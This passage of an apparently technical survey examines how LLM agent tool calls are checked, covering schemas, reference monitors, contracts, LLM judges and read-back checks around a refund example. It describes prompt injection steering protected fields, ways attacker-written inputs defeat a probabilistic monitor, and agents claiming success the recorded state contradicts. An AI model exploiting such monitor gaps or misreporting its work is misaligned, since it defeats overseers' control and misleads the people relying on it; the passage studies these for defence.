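In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this authority laundering and tests whether schemas prevent it. The experiment compared three conditions on 192 cases. In the first, the model read text that an attacker could write and chose actions freely. In the second, its output also had to fit a schema. The third used Santos-Grueiro's own system, CXI. The schema constrained the call the model proposed, not the result a tool returned. A *sink* is the endpoint where a call takes effect,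 such as a file write or a database operation, and a *protected field* selects, authorises or sets the details of that effect.

| Measure | No schema | Schema only | CXI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected fields derived from attacker-writable text | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Use of the malicious sink | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Admission of benign actions | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unauthorised execution | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

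All four measures are rates, so 1.000 means always and 0.000 means never. The top row measures how often text that an attacker could write determined what went into a protected field. Judging by its name, use of the malicious sink appears to measure how often the call went to an endpoint that served the attacker. Admission of benign actions measures how often legitimate actions got through. Unauthorised execution, the main security measure, is how often a protected value, an effect or the call itself reached a sink without the necessary authority.

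The schema eliminated use of the malicious sink, presumably because the permitted format excluded that endpoint, and it allowed every benign action. But unauthorised execution stayed at 1.000. The calls now went to acceptable endpoints in the correct format, while attacker-writable text still determined their protected fields. In the shop, the agent would call the real `refund_order` instead of an unknown payment tool, but the customer's message would still determine whether the refund had approval.

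Rates of exactly zero and one suggest that the cases isolate a mechanism rather than sample ordinary traffic, so they don't estimate how often agents go wrong. But models do propose unauthorised field values when they have the opportunity. In one adversarial test, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) did so in 196 of 300 cases. A prompt that explained the field policy reduced this to 67. In a separate sandbox check with 48 episodes, checking only the schema admitted all six unsafe actions, as did having no gate. CXI blocked all six and allowed the six clean actions.

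CXI achieves this by tracking which sources could have influenced each value and deciding separately for each field whether the value may be used there. Trusted code may extract a file path from an attacker-writable log, check it and release it for use in one particular field. That release doesn't cover any other field, and the word "approved" from the same log can't fill an approval field. The agent may still quote the log in a comment, where it counts as untrusted text for whatever program reads it next. This works only if people classify the fields correctly and, as with any reference monitor, nothing can bypass the gate.

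An authorised action can still be the wrong one. Santos-Grueiro ran CXI on 400 software tasks and observed no unauthorised execution, and the agents completed 231 of the tasks safely. Most of the others stopped earlier because the model's output was unreadable or lacked authorisation for its effect, but in 35 cases an authorised action ran and the task still failed.

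## Why kernels check structure and not meaning

Kernels rarely check more than the structure of a tool's result, even though a valid result can hide a lot about what the tool did. There are four plausible reasons for this. The kernel may lack the necessary information, nobody may have specified what each tool should do, it may be impossible to compute whether the tool did it, or the check may belong elsewhere in the system. Only the lack of information is a hard limit, and it applies only while the kernel has no information beyond its own records.

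### The same result from two different worlds

Schema validation can't distinguish the two refund runs compared earlier, which had the same request and result. Much more powerful tests have the same problem. Suppose a test can run any program on the result, the request *a*, and everything else the kernel has recorded, *k*, such as earlier calls and how long this one took. Suppose also that *k* is identical in the two runs. In run 1 the processor makes the refund, and in run 0 it doesn't.

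- A deterministic test *T*(*a*, *r*, *k*) has the same inputs in both runs, so it gives the same verdict in both.
- The execution semantics *E* holds in run 1 and fails in run 0.
- If *T* passes both runs, it is wrong about run 0. If it fails both, it is wrong about run 1.

Randomness in the checker doesn't help. A language model that reads the same data in both runs accepts the result with the same probability *p* in each. It is therefore wrong with probability *p* in run 0 and 1 − *p* in run 1, and these add up to 1 however capable the model is.

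Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, apply the same reasoning to permissions, following an older result on digital-rights licences. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, one for A or B and the other for A or C. When it requests A, the monitor must immediately use up one of them. If the monitor uses the first, a later request for B fails, and if it uses the second, a later request for C fails. Both sequences begin with the same request, so no deterministic rule based only on the requests so far can handle both. The monitor would need advance information about the next request or a way to postpone the choice.

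The refund argument shows that a test of the result alone must be wrong in some cases, but not how often. If one call in 10,000 returns `completed` without making a refund, a kernel that accepts every valid result is rarely wrong. But the kernel can't measure this rate from the results, because they are identical whether or not the refund was made. It needs an input that differs between the two cases, such as the processor's list of refunds.

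### No specification to check against

Even if the kernel could read the processor's records, it would need a specification of what they should contain. An MCP tool's description is only prose, so someone would have to write *E* for each tool.

Software testers call this the oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys research on how to get one. It formally defines an oracle *D* that takes a sequence of inputs and observations and returns true or false, though it may have no answer for some sequences. Observations can include the state of a database as well as the program's output. An ideal oracle *G* always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct (*D* implies *G*) and complete if it accepts everything correct (*G* implies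 *D*).

By this standard, schema validation is a weak oracle. It isn't sound, because it accepts `completed` even when the processor has done nothing. It can be complete if the schema is well chosen, but a closed schema that rejects a harmless new `currency` field makes it incomplete.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. In 317, it comes from a formal specification. In another 245, it is derived from something else, such as the program's documentation or an earlier version. Another 76 rely on implicit oracles, which detect only obvious faults such as crashes, and the remaining 56 address cases with no automatic oracle. Agent OS Kernel uses an implicit oracle, because it counts a call as failed only if the tool's code raises an exception. A kernel could instead derive an oracle from the tool's description, but about a tenth of the descriptions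 that DCIChecker examined didn't match the code.

Most industrial testers also lack formal specifications, according to Barr and colleagues, so people have to judge the output by hand. But unlike a kernel, testers can choose inputs with known answers, and they can often reset the system and run it again. A kernel has to judge a live refund whose correct outcome nobody worked out beforehand.

Even careful authors leave things out of a specification. In the main example in *Agenra*, an agent must send Alice the public part of a private report, once. The original policy let the agent send her any public text, even if it was unrelated to the report. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from earlier agent trials, this policy allowed five that it should have rejected. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that extracts the report's public fields. The new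 rule rejected all five calls and still allowed all six legitimate ways of doing the task. But an agent can still run an attacker's text through that tool and send the output, and stopping that takes another rule.

The specification is therefore missing because of the effort it takes to write. A shop can write down the few conditions that matter most for its own refunds, but the developer of a general-purpose kernel can't do this for tools that users will connect later.

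### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend on what a program computes, regardless of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can decide, for every tool, whether the tool handles every refund request correctly. If one could, it could also decide whether any program *Q* eventually stops. We could build a tool that runs *Q*, ignores its output and then makes the refund correctly. This tool is correct if *Q* stops, but it never makes a refund if *Q* runs forever, so deciding whether the tool is correct would also decide whether *Q* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

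No kernel can read arbitrary tool code and always decide correctly whether it will do what it should. An analysis can still judge most programs correctly, with some errors, as DCIChecker does, or it can succeed on particular programs. For example, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues proved properties of their own monitor in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about code.

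Checking one finished run is much easier, because *S*, *a*, *r* and *S'* are fixed and the relevant parts are finite records. To test the refund, a program compares the processor's lists from before and after the call, finds the new entry, and compares its number, order and amount with those in *a* and *r*. This comparison always terminates. It requires readable state and a specification, but not a prediction of what the tool's code would do on other inputs.

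A kernel can't in general determine whether a call that hasn't returned ever will, so it has to set a time limit and treat the outcome as unknown when it expires. Rice's theorem applies again when a tool returns a program. If a coding tool must return a function that sorts every possible list, checking the result means checking all runs of that function. Computability isn't what stops a kernel from checking the effects of refunds, emails and database updates.

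### The end-to-end argument

A kernel with built-in checks for every tool would need rules for refunds, calendars, file systems and anything else its users connect. These rules would make the kernel larger and slower, and make it hard to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, made a general case against putting a function in a shared layer when it depends on knowledge that only the applications at the two ends of a communication system have. The system in between can't provide such a function completely, though a partial version may improve performance.

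The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer's disk to another's. The network can check every packet for damage in transit, but a faulty disk, a bug in the copying software or a crash can also corrupt the file. The application therefore needs its own check. After the file arrives, the receiving program reads it back from disk, computes a checksum and sends it to the sender, which compares it with the original's checksum. With this check in place, a more reliable network reduces retries but doesn't affect whether the final copy is correct.

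A network at MIT verified checksums on each hop between gateways, and programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. But the data was unprotected inside each gateway, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. Schema validation has a similar limit to per-hop checksums. It checks the data that reaches the kernel, but the fault may be in the tool or in the payment processor behind it.

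Saltzer and colleagues also discuss the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, which sent the sender an acknowledgement when a message reached its target computer. This was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the target had acted on the message. Only the target application could send that acknowledgement ("I did it"). In the refund example, `completed` is an acknowledgement of this kind, but it comes from the tool and not from the processor that moves the money.

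Partial checks are still useful. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives whole only about 37% of the time, so simple retries inside the network save a lot of work. Schema validation also saves work when it catches a renamed field on the first call.

The analogy is weak because the two ends of a file transfer cooperate, whereas one end of an agent's tool call is a language model that prompt injection can steer. The final check therefore has to be in trusted application code. Saltzer and colleagues do allow for central controls on misbehaving programs. For instance, a network might encrypt all traffic so that no program can deliberately expose data. A kernel's allow-list has the same justification. Their argument therefore fits the common division of labour, in which the kernel enforces permissions and leaves checks of meaning to the application. But the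 argument is about which component has the information a check needs, so it doesn't prevent the kernel from running a check that the application supplies.

### What an execution monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by observing the steps of a running program and stopping the program before a forbidden step. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. By definition, such a monitor has only the steps it observes as information, so its decisions can't depend on what the program will do later or might have done in another run.

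The monitor must therefore judge each execution separately. If an execution breaks the policy, the monitor must be able to reject it after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later may make it acceptable again. Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which informally require that no "bad thing" ever happens. Schneider showed that an execution monitor can enforce only safety properties, and noted that it can't enforce all of them.

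Access control is a safety property, because an unauthorised attempt is a definite bad event. A rule that nobody may wait forever for a resource is not, because any wait so far could still end. It becomes one if it sets a maximum waiting time. Similarly, no finite record can disprove the claim that a customer will eventually receive the money, but if the claim includes a five-day deadline, a record of five days without payment disproves it.

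Even with a deadline, a monitor can only detect the breach, since it can't stop the fifth day from ending. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, refine Schneider's account by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. An action kernel can prevent `refund_order` from starting and can observe its result. If the transfer itself happens on another company's server, the kernel can neither prevent nor observe it. The kernel can therefore enforce "no refund without permission", but to enforce "no `completed` without a refund" it would need a way to observe the processor's state or control its actions.

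### How two current monitors rely on their tools

The monitor in *Agenra* relies on a declared list of effects for each tool. The email tool's list, for example, includes sending a message to the given recipient. Before a call runs, the monitor compares these effects with the user's and the application's permission lists and deducts the call from a quota. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues state that this assumes tools perform only their declared effects. They also show that when a batch tool's declaration listed fewer effects than the tool performed, the monitor admitted an undeclared deletion.

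The monitor also relies on some tools for facts. In the report example, Alice's address may come only from one directory lookup, so an attacker can't supply another address in an email. But if the directory is compromised and returns the wrong address, the monitor can follow its rule correctly and still permit a message to the wrong person. If the directory later returns a different address, the monitor blocks both addresses for the rest of the task. This catches inconsistent answers, though possibly after the message has gone out, but not an address that is consistently wrong.

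The monitor handles failed calls more cautiously. An admitted call uses up quota even if the tool reports an error, because the outcome may be unknown. If the shop allowed one refund per order, an agent that lost the processor's reply couldn't pay the customer twice by retrying. But if the first call had done nothing, the customer would get no money until someone raised the quota. The quota also wouldn't stop a tool from resending its request internally.

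Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe a monitor that predicts what each call will do. It keeps a model of the state, *m*, and before running call *a* it computes

*m'* = Δ(*m*, *a*).

The transition model Δ has a rule for each tool. For example, the rule for a copying tool might say that a copy of a sensitive file is also sensitive. If the policy forbids *m'*, the monitor blocks the call. Otherwise the tool runs and *m'* becomes the monitor's current state. Neither the result *r* nor the actual state *S'* appears in the formula. A refund monitor built this way would record the refund as made even if the processor had done nothing, and every later prediction would start from that mistake.

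The model can allow for tools that sometimes fail. In one example, an agent redacts `a.txt`, merges it with `b.txt` and sends the result to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events were independent, the probability of a leak would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. But the redaction tool might fail only when `a.txt` is sensitive, and those failures might never coincide with a sensitive `b.txt`. The monitor calculates the risk for this worst case, which is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks messages at a risk of 0.3 would block this one, but would allow it if it treated the events as independent.

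The bound holds only if the failure rate is right. Engineers estimate the rate by testing the tool, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't influence when it fails. Suppose an attacker writes `a.txt` so that the redaction tool always fails on it. The probability of a leak is then at least 0.9, but the monitor still computes 0.3.

Their evaluation doesn't test this assumption that real tools behave as Δ predicts. On two sets of agent tasks, the monitor blocked every action it should have blocked at all three risk thresholds. But the researchers determined which actions those were by solving the same model exactly, with randomly generated probabilities, so the perfect score shows only that their fast approximation doesn't underestimate the model's risk.

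Writing Δ is also difficult. Even the simple shell tasks in the evaluation included commands such as `xargs`, which runs other commands, and the researchers had to model these by hand. They warn that an incomplete rule can let an attacker disguise a harmful action as a permitted one. Many agents also write and run scripts as they work, so nobody can write rules for those scripts in advance.

The added delay depends heavily on the kind of check. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for the agent tasks and almost 2 seconds for a set of more complex security problems. With the monitor in *Agenra*, entire workflows of three to five calls took 1 to 3 milliseconds, including the time to run the local tools.

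### Running checks that other people write

A kernel can apply domain knowledge that others supply. The shop or the payment company could write a check for `refund_order`, and the kernel could run it after every call, giving it the request, the result and any state the kernel can read. The kernel would only have to ensure that the check always runs, protect it from the agent and record the verdict. Such a check could go, for example, in the optional hook after execution in Sohail and Haider's system.

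Schneider's analysis supports this arrangement. Execution monitors that run together enforce all their policies at once. Adding a monitor can only rule out more executions, so it never violates a safety property that the others enforce. An overly strict monitor may block legitimate work, however. This reasoning assumes that the added check only observes and stops things. A check with permission to issue refunds could cause new harm, so the added check should have read-only access.

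Putting checks outside the kernel largely answers the design objection, because the kernel stays small and the people with the relevant knowledge write the rules, as the end-to-end argument recommends. But the system still depends on those checks being correct, and a check that always passes is worse than none if people rely on it. For some tasks, a small core can avoid trusting the outside code. In *Agenra*, when a developer changes an agent's permissions, a Python program proposes evidence that the old workflows will still run, and Lean code verifies that evidence, so an error in the proposal can't get a bad change certified. A kernel can't do the same for a refund check that returns only "pass", because the check supplies no evidence to verify.

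The specification problem moves to people better placed to solve it, but someone still has to do the work for each tool, and most popular MCP servers don't even have output schemas. Rice's theorem was never an obstacle to checking a finished refund. The lack of information remains, so a check that received only *a*, *r* and *k* would give the same verdict whether or not the customer got the money, even if the payment company's own engineers wrote it.

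## Contracts that compare a result with the request

The shop could write its check for `refund_order` as a contract. A contract has a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which must hold after it. A kernel checks the contract against the request and its own records as well as the result, so it can catch errors that an output schema can't.

### Hoare triples and design by contract

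In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare introduced a notation for such conditions, which most authors now write as

{*P*} *t* {*Q*}.

A Hoare triple means that if *P* is true before program *t* starts, *Q* will be true when *t* finishes. Hoare's example is a program that divides *x* by *y* by repeated subtraction. It has no precondition, and its postcondition requires the remainder to be smaller than *y* and *x* to equal the remainder plus *y* times the quotient. A schema could require only that the output be two non-negative integers. A program that always returned quotient 3 and remainder 1 would pass that schema, but it would usually fail Hoare's postcondition because few divisions have that answer.

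The triple can hold even if the program never finishes. If *y* is 0, Hoare's program subtracts 0 forever, so there is never a result to test. Hoare's rules also assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects, but tools such as `refund_order` are used for their side effects. He warned that in a language that permits side effects, a proof must first show that there are none.

Hoare wanted to prove that a triple holds for every possible run by reasoning from the program's code. A kernel often doesn't have the tool's code, so it tests *P* and *Q* on one call at a time.

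Meyer (1992) presented design by contract in *Applying "Design by Contract"* as a way to make software more reliable. It treats the two conditions as an agreement between a caller and the routine it calls. *Design by Contract*, Venners's interview with Meyer, quotes him describing this agreement as an "explicit roster of mutual obligation and benefits". Lecture notes by Gotshalks (2009) use the example of a routine that looks up an element in a table. The caller must supply a row and column within range, and the routine must then return the element at that position. The caller is at fault if either value is out of range, while the routine is at fault if both are in range and it returns the wrong element.

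Gotshalks adds that a routine should never test its own precondition, because duplicate checks make software larger and add more places for errors. This is reasonable when programmers on both sides keep to the contract. But an agent's calls come from a language model that may break the contract, and the tool may belong to strangers, so the kernel has to test both the precondition and the postcondition itself.

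*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines what a precondition adds to an agent's tool. Let *D*(*a*, *S*, *S'*) hold when request *a* can take the tool from state *S* to state *S'*. The tool with a precondition then has the relation

Pre(*a*, *S*) ∧ *D*(*a*, *S*, *S'*).

The tool can run in fewer states, but its code stays the same, so in those states it can still do everything it could do before, including the wrong thing.

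### A contract for the refund tool

Let *k* again be the kernel's records, which now include the shop's order details as the kernel last read them. A contract for `refund_order` could look like this:

```
before the call:
  a.order_id is an order in k, and the order is refundable
  refunded(k, a.order_id) + a.amount <= price(k, a.order_id)
after the call:
  r.order_id = a.order_id
  r.amount = a.amount
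  r.refund_id is not already in k
```

`refunded` adds up the refunds recorded so far for the order. The contract tests the total before the call because a test afterward couldn't recover the money. Suppose order `A-1042` cost 60.00 and has no earlier refunds, and the agent requests a refund of 40.00.

| Event | Output schema | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result gives the order as `A-1024` | Accepts | Rejects |
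| The result gives the amount as `25.00` | Accepts | Rejects |
| The result repeats the number of an older refund | Accepts | Rejects |
| After a successful refund, the agent requests another 40.00 | Has no result to check | Refuses the call, because 80.00 exceeds 60.00 |
| The result is correct in every field, but the processor made no refund | Accepts | Accepts |

The first two rejections are possible only if the tool takes `order_id` and `amount` from the processor's reply instead of copying them from the request. The limit on the total would still allow a second refund of 40.00 if the order had cost 90.00.

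The contract would accept all six failures described earlier because they all have the same request and the same result. It catches a wrong order or a partial refund only when the tool accurately reports what it did.

### How ToolGate uses contracts

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, built a system that gives every tool a contract. The system keeps a "trusted" state, a list of entries that each have a key, a value and a type. This state is the system's own record, so it corresponds to *k* and not to the state of the world, *S*. A request goes through these steps:

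1. The system fills the trusted state from the user's question. For a question about New York's weather, it stores `location` with the value "New York".
2. When the model asks for a tool, the system searches its catalogue for descriptions with a similar meaning and ranks the best matches, ten by default.
3. It skips any tool whose precondition is false in the trusted state. The weather tool's precondition is only that a location exists.
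4. It generates arguments for a remaining tool and runs it.
5. It tests whether the result is well formed and satisfies the postcondition *Q*(*k*, *r*).
6. If both tests succeed, the system commits the result, which means that it adds the data to the trusted state and shows it to the model. Otherwise it discards the result, leaves the trusted state unchanged and tries the next tool.

The postcondition *Q* doesn't include the call's arguments, so it can compare the result with the request only if the trusted state contains what the user asked for. The trusted state in the weather example does contain the request, but the published postcondition doesn't use it. It requires a temperature, a condition and a humidity of the right types, so a report for the wrong city, such as Manchester, would pass. The corresponding check for a video search requires each video to have a title and an address.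 Liu and colleagues label parts of these checks "semantic", but an output schema could express both checks in full.

Their contract for a tool that lists files does compare values, requiring the listing to match the one in the system's symbolic copy of the file system. This would catch an invented listing, but it would also reject a true one if another program had added a file since the system made its copy.

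None of these postconditions checks the outside world. If `refund_order` returned the usual result without making a refund, ToolGate would still commit the refund to its trusted state. If the customer then complained that no money had arrived and the agent tried again, the precondition in the refund contract above would block the call because the trusted state already contained a refund of 40.00.

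Liu and colleagues sketch a proof that every run of the system is safe if the contracts keep the trusted state well typed and consistent. A run is "safe" if the system updates its records only with results that passed their postconditions, though the records could still be false.

Discarding a result doesn't undo the call either. In one example, the first weather service returns 72 degrees and sunshine but no humidity, so ToolGate marks the tool as failed and calls a second service. Repeating a weather lookup does little harm, but if a refund result lacked `refund_id`, the second tool could pay the customer again. ToolGate also prompts the model to keep trying when tools fail.

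### What ToolGate's tests found

Liu and colleagues tested the system on ToolBench, a collection of tasks for more than 16,000 web APIs, and on three areas of MCP-Universe, which runs agents against real MCP servers. They also measured average success on MCP-Universe with parts of the contracts switched off.

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 57.0% | 38.0% |
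| No preconditions | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| No postconditions | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Neither | 37.6% | 27.2% |

Postconditions mattered more than preconditions for both models, but the three areas contain only 118 tasks. GPT-5.2 passed about 5 fewer tasks without preconditions and about 13 fewer without postconditions, but Liu and colleagues give no error margins. In three groups of ToolBench tasks, GPT-5.2 passed 85.5% to 93.0% with the full system and 62.5% to 74.5% without contracts.

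The contracts clearly help ToolGate, but an agent may not need them to do well. ToolChain*, a rival method that plans chains of calls without contracts, reached 51.5% on MCP-Universe with GPT-5.2 and came within about 3 points of ToolGate's pass rates on ToolBench.

On MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of attempted calls. Preconditions stopped 17.6% of calls, and in nearly half of those cases the model had invented a value, such as a file identifier. Postconditions rejected another 11.8%: 6.3% for empty results, 3.7% for a semantic mismatch and 1.8% for inconsistent updates to the state. Empty results were more than half of the postconditions' rejections, and a strict schema could catch many of them without a contract, since the keyword `minItems` can require a list to have at least one item.

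Liu and colleagues don't report how many rejected results were correct. An empty result can be the right answer, for example when the agent looks up the past refunds of a customer who has never had one. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a finer rule for business agents. The system labels each piece of required evidence as resolved, as an empty match (the search worked but found nothing), as a failed lookup, or as stale. The contract then specifies whether an empty match proves absence, which depends on how complete the source is.

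Another reason for caution about *ToolGate* is that its conclusion and limitations describe a benchmark that tests whether models know when to refuse a tool, not the system in the rest of the preprint. The final text evidently wasn't checked, so an independent replication would be valuable, though the figures may still be right.

### Checking a command before it runs

For some calls, the computer already has the rules that a precondition needs. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this with 9,930 shell commands for 482 installed programs. A fifth were valid examples written by people. The rest were split equally among four kinds of error: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option and an invalid short option.

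Without running the command, the checker uses the shell to parse it, looks for the program on the machine, and compares each option with those in the program's help pages. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, usually in under 3 milliseconds.

All 198 false alarms came from the option check, because the checker had failed to extract some real options from the help pages. The checks for syntax and missing programs raised no false alarms. They caught exactly half of the errors because syntax errors and missing programs made up half of the invalid commands, so the share could be quite different for a real agent.

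The test set also contained four invalid commands for every valid one. If only 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, the checker would flag about 48 invalid commands and 95 valid ones out of every 1,000. Althoubi's proposed arrangement works better when most commands are valid, because only the two exact checks block a command and a suspicious option produces a warning.

Althoubi's checker passes a command that deletes the wrong folder if its syntax, program and options are valid, because it doesn't check intent. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a check that also covers the agent's current workspace. This check treats a coding agent's proposed call as hallucinated if any condition the call relies on is false at that moment.

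A request can also include its own condition, such as text that the file must contain before it is edited. Althoubi wrote each of 640 edits to Python files in several formats, then changed the files slightly before applying the edits. When edits specified their location by line number, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the code to replace and required an exact match never changed the wrong place, because they failed with an error when the quotation no longer matched. With fuzzy matching, 2.3% of single edits and 39.3% of edits with several parts were silently misapplied.

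The same idea could work for refunds. The agent could send the customer's name and the item along with the order number, `A-1042`, and the tool could refuse if they didn't match the order. A mistyped order number would then usually cause an error instead of a refund to the wrong customer.

### Language models as judges

Code can compare two amounts, but it can't easily determine whether a customer agreed to a partial refund, so some systems use a language model for such questions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which checks an agent's proposed changes before they run. Code tests facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. An answer counts against a proposed change only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

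JevAct returns a flagged call to the agent with feedback. After flagging two versions, it runs the next one without a check so that the agent can't get stuck. JevAct can therefore improve an agent's work, but it isn't a reference monitor, because a persistent or manipulated model could get a forbidden refund on its third attempt.

On 114 telecom support tasks, JevAct raised the share solved in all three runs by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models. On 50 airline tasks, the share rose for four models and fell for two. These comparisons include the benefit of a second attempt, so they don't measure the judge's accuracy.

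Other systems use a model to judge the result. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu et al., 2026) describes HEART, in which a Verifier passes or fails each tool result based on whether the step achieved its task, the arguments were consistent, the tool ran properly and the result meets the constraints. If the result fails, the agent goes back to planning. HEART completed 84% of 50 real-world tasks, but this figure covers the whole system and doesn't measure how often the Verifier is wrong.

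Judges have shown high error rates when researchers measured them directly. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a model judged customer-support agents' final answers without seeing the steps behind them. It flagged 33.0% of correct runs as faulty, even though it had been told that an answer it couldn't verify wasn't necessarily wrong.

A judge that can read the steps may still be poor at telling failures from successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim success when the recorded state contradicts the claim. It tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt on τ²-bench, the benchmark that supplied JevAct's telecom and airline tasks. It scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification.

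Judges do better on some tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) used a model to judge 120 attempts at desktop software tasks from a record of the agent's steps and screenshots. The model agreed with human reviewers on 95 attempts, while a program that read the application's state agreed with them on 113. All three studies judged whole tasks, so their figures don't apply directly to judging a single tool result. But a judge of a single result usually has less evidence, and no judge can distinguish a true refund result from an identical false one.

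A judge's score also doesn't give a known error rate. *E-valuator* (2025) offers a statistical method that keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen limit. This makes alarms more credible, but it doesn't show how many failures the judge misses.

### Who writes the contracts

Song gives the main responsibility to the business. The process owner approves what the agent should do, with help from experts, and a lead engineer helps write the evidence requirements and maintains the tests. The contract has a version number and is marked "approved" only after a review, so its author can't approve it alone. In the shop, the refunds manager would set the limit on the total, and an engineer would find the database field that contains the price. Song says neither of the method's two case studies is a controlled experiment.

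Simple contracts can take little work to write. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synapse-Control*, build "micro-contracts" from interface documentation and hand-written templates, and estimate that the templates for one domain take a few person-hours. Each micro-contract for a programming interface contains the function's name, its required arguments, their documented types and constraints, and information about what the function returns. Input and output schemas already contain most of this. The system sends these contracts to the agent's model as advice and doesn't block calls that break them.

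That difference affects how much assurance a contract gives. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how programs constrain their calls to language models, distinguishes three levels of assurance: a program can state a rule only in the prompt, test it in code, or prevent the model from breaking it. The rule "Never refund more than the price" is weak in a prompt and much stronger as a precondition that the kernel checks.

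*Contract2Tool* (2026) uses a language model to draft a contract stating a tool's preconditions, effects and level of risk. For a tool that updates a calendar, the contract might require an event identifier, list an updated event as the effect and mark the risk as high. A second step translates the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary, so that "event identifier" means the same thing in every contract. This step catches invalid terms, but it can miss an incorrect condition that uses valid ones.

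Evidence from ordinary programming suggests that models write true postconditions more reliably than useful ones. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 99% of the postconditions that small models wrote for Python functions held for correct code. That study didn't test whether the postconditions were complete, and a condition such as "the result is not empty" also holds for most wrong answers. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) found that models tend to write simple postconditions that constrain only the output. A postcondition for `refund_order` that constrains only *r* doesn't compare it with the request, so it has the same main weakness as a schema.

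A contract that a model derives from a tool's code will probably treat any bug as intended behaviour, and one derived from the tool's description will repeat any false claims in it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model could propose conditions from documentation if each condition is kept with the passage it came from. The system would admit a condition only if that passage supported it. They haven't tested this extension, and the passage itself can be wrong.

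Some fields already have formal rules that people wrote for other purposes, though few shops have them for refunds. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ontology for chemistry, a machine-readable description of which kinds of things exist and how they may relate. An agent turns the ontology into tools that check these rules whenever a model adds a record, so the model has to satisfy rules that chemists agreed on beforehand.

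### What a wrong contract does

A contract can be so strict that it rejects correct results. Trinity College Dublin's *Design by Contract*, a set of teaching notes, gives a square-root function the postcondition that the result times itself equals the input. Computers usually round square roots, so a correct program's result for an input of 2 would typically fail this test by a tiny amount. Similarly, if a payment processor reported 40.00 as 4000 cents, the refund contract would reject every correct refund.

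A precondition that is too strict blocks legitimate calls, which is annoying but easy to notice. An overly strict postcondition is more dangerous because, as with a failed schema check, the money may already have moved. If the kernel discards the result, that refund no longer counts towards the limit on the total. The kernel should instead count the 40.00 until someone has checked whether the money moved.

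A loose contract gives no such warning, because it accepts bad results along with good ones.

Testing can expose clauses that are too strict or too loose. To catch strict ones, JevAct's compiler drops any question on which its judge confidently reports a violation in more than 10% of a tool's calls during development. The researchers also switched off a check on when agents may hand a customer to a person, because in the airline tasks it flagged 26% of the handovers in runs that otherwise succeeded. To find loose clauses, the shop could take recorded refund results, change `A-1042` to `A-1024` or 40.00 to 25.00, and count how many of the altered results the contract still accepts.

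## Reading the state back after a call

A contract that compares a result with its request still accepts a plausible result for a refund that never happened. To catch that failure, the kernel needs evidence about *S'*, the state after the call. A read-back check gets this evidence by running a read-only query after the call to test whether the intended effect is present. For example, after `refund_order` returns, the kernel could query the payment processor for every refund on order `A-1042` and look for one of 40.00.

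*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts such checks in a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool call. It mainly addresses agents that repeat a call because they can't tell whether the first attempt worked.

### Non-atomic failures

Mansoor and colleagues call a tool atomic if its response faithfully reflects the change from *S* to *S'*. An atomic refund tool either makes the refund and reports it, or makes no refund and reports that. Tools that work over a network often fall short of this, and the wrapper is meant for four kinds of failure:

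- **Timeout after dispatch.** The processor receives the request and may make the refund, but no reply arrives in time.
- **Delayed visibility.** The refund goes through, but a query straight afterwards doesn't show it yet.
- **Partial success.** Only some steps of a longer operation take effect. The tool may report success anyway.
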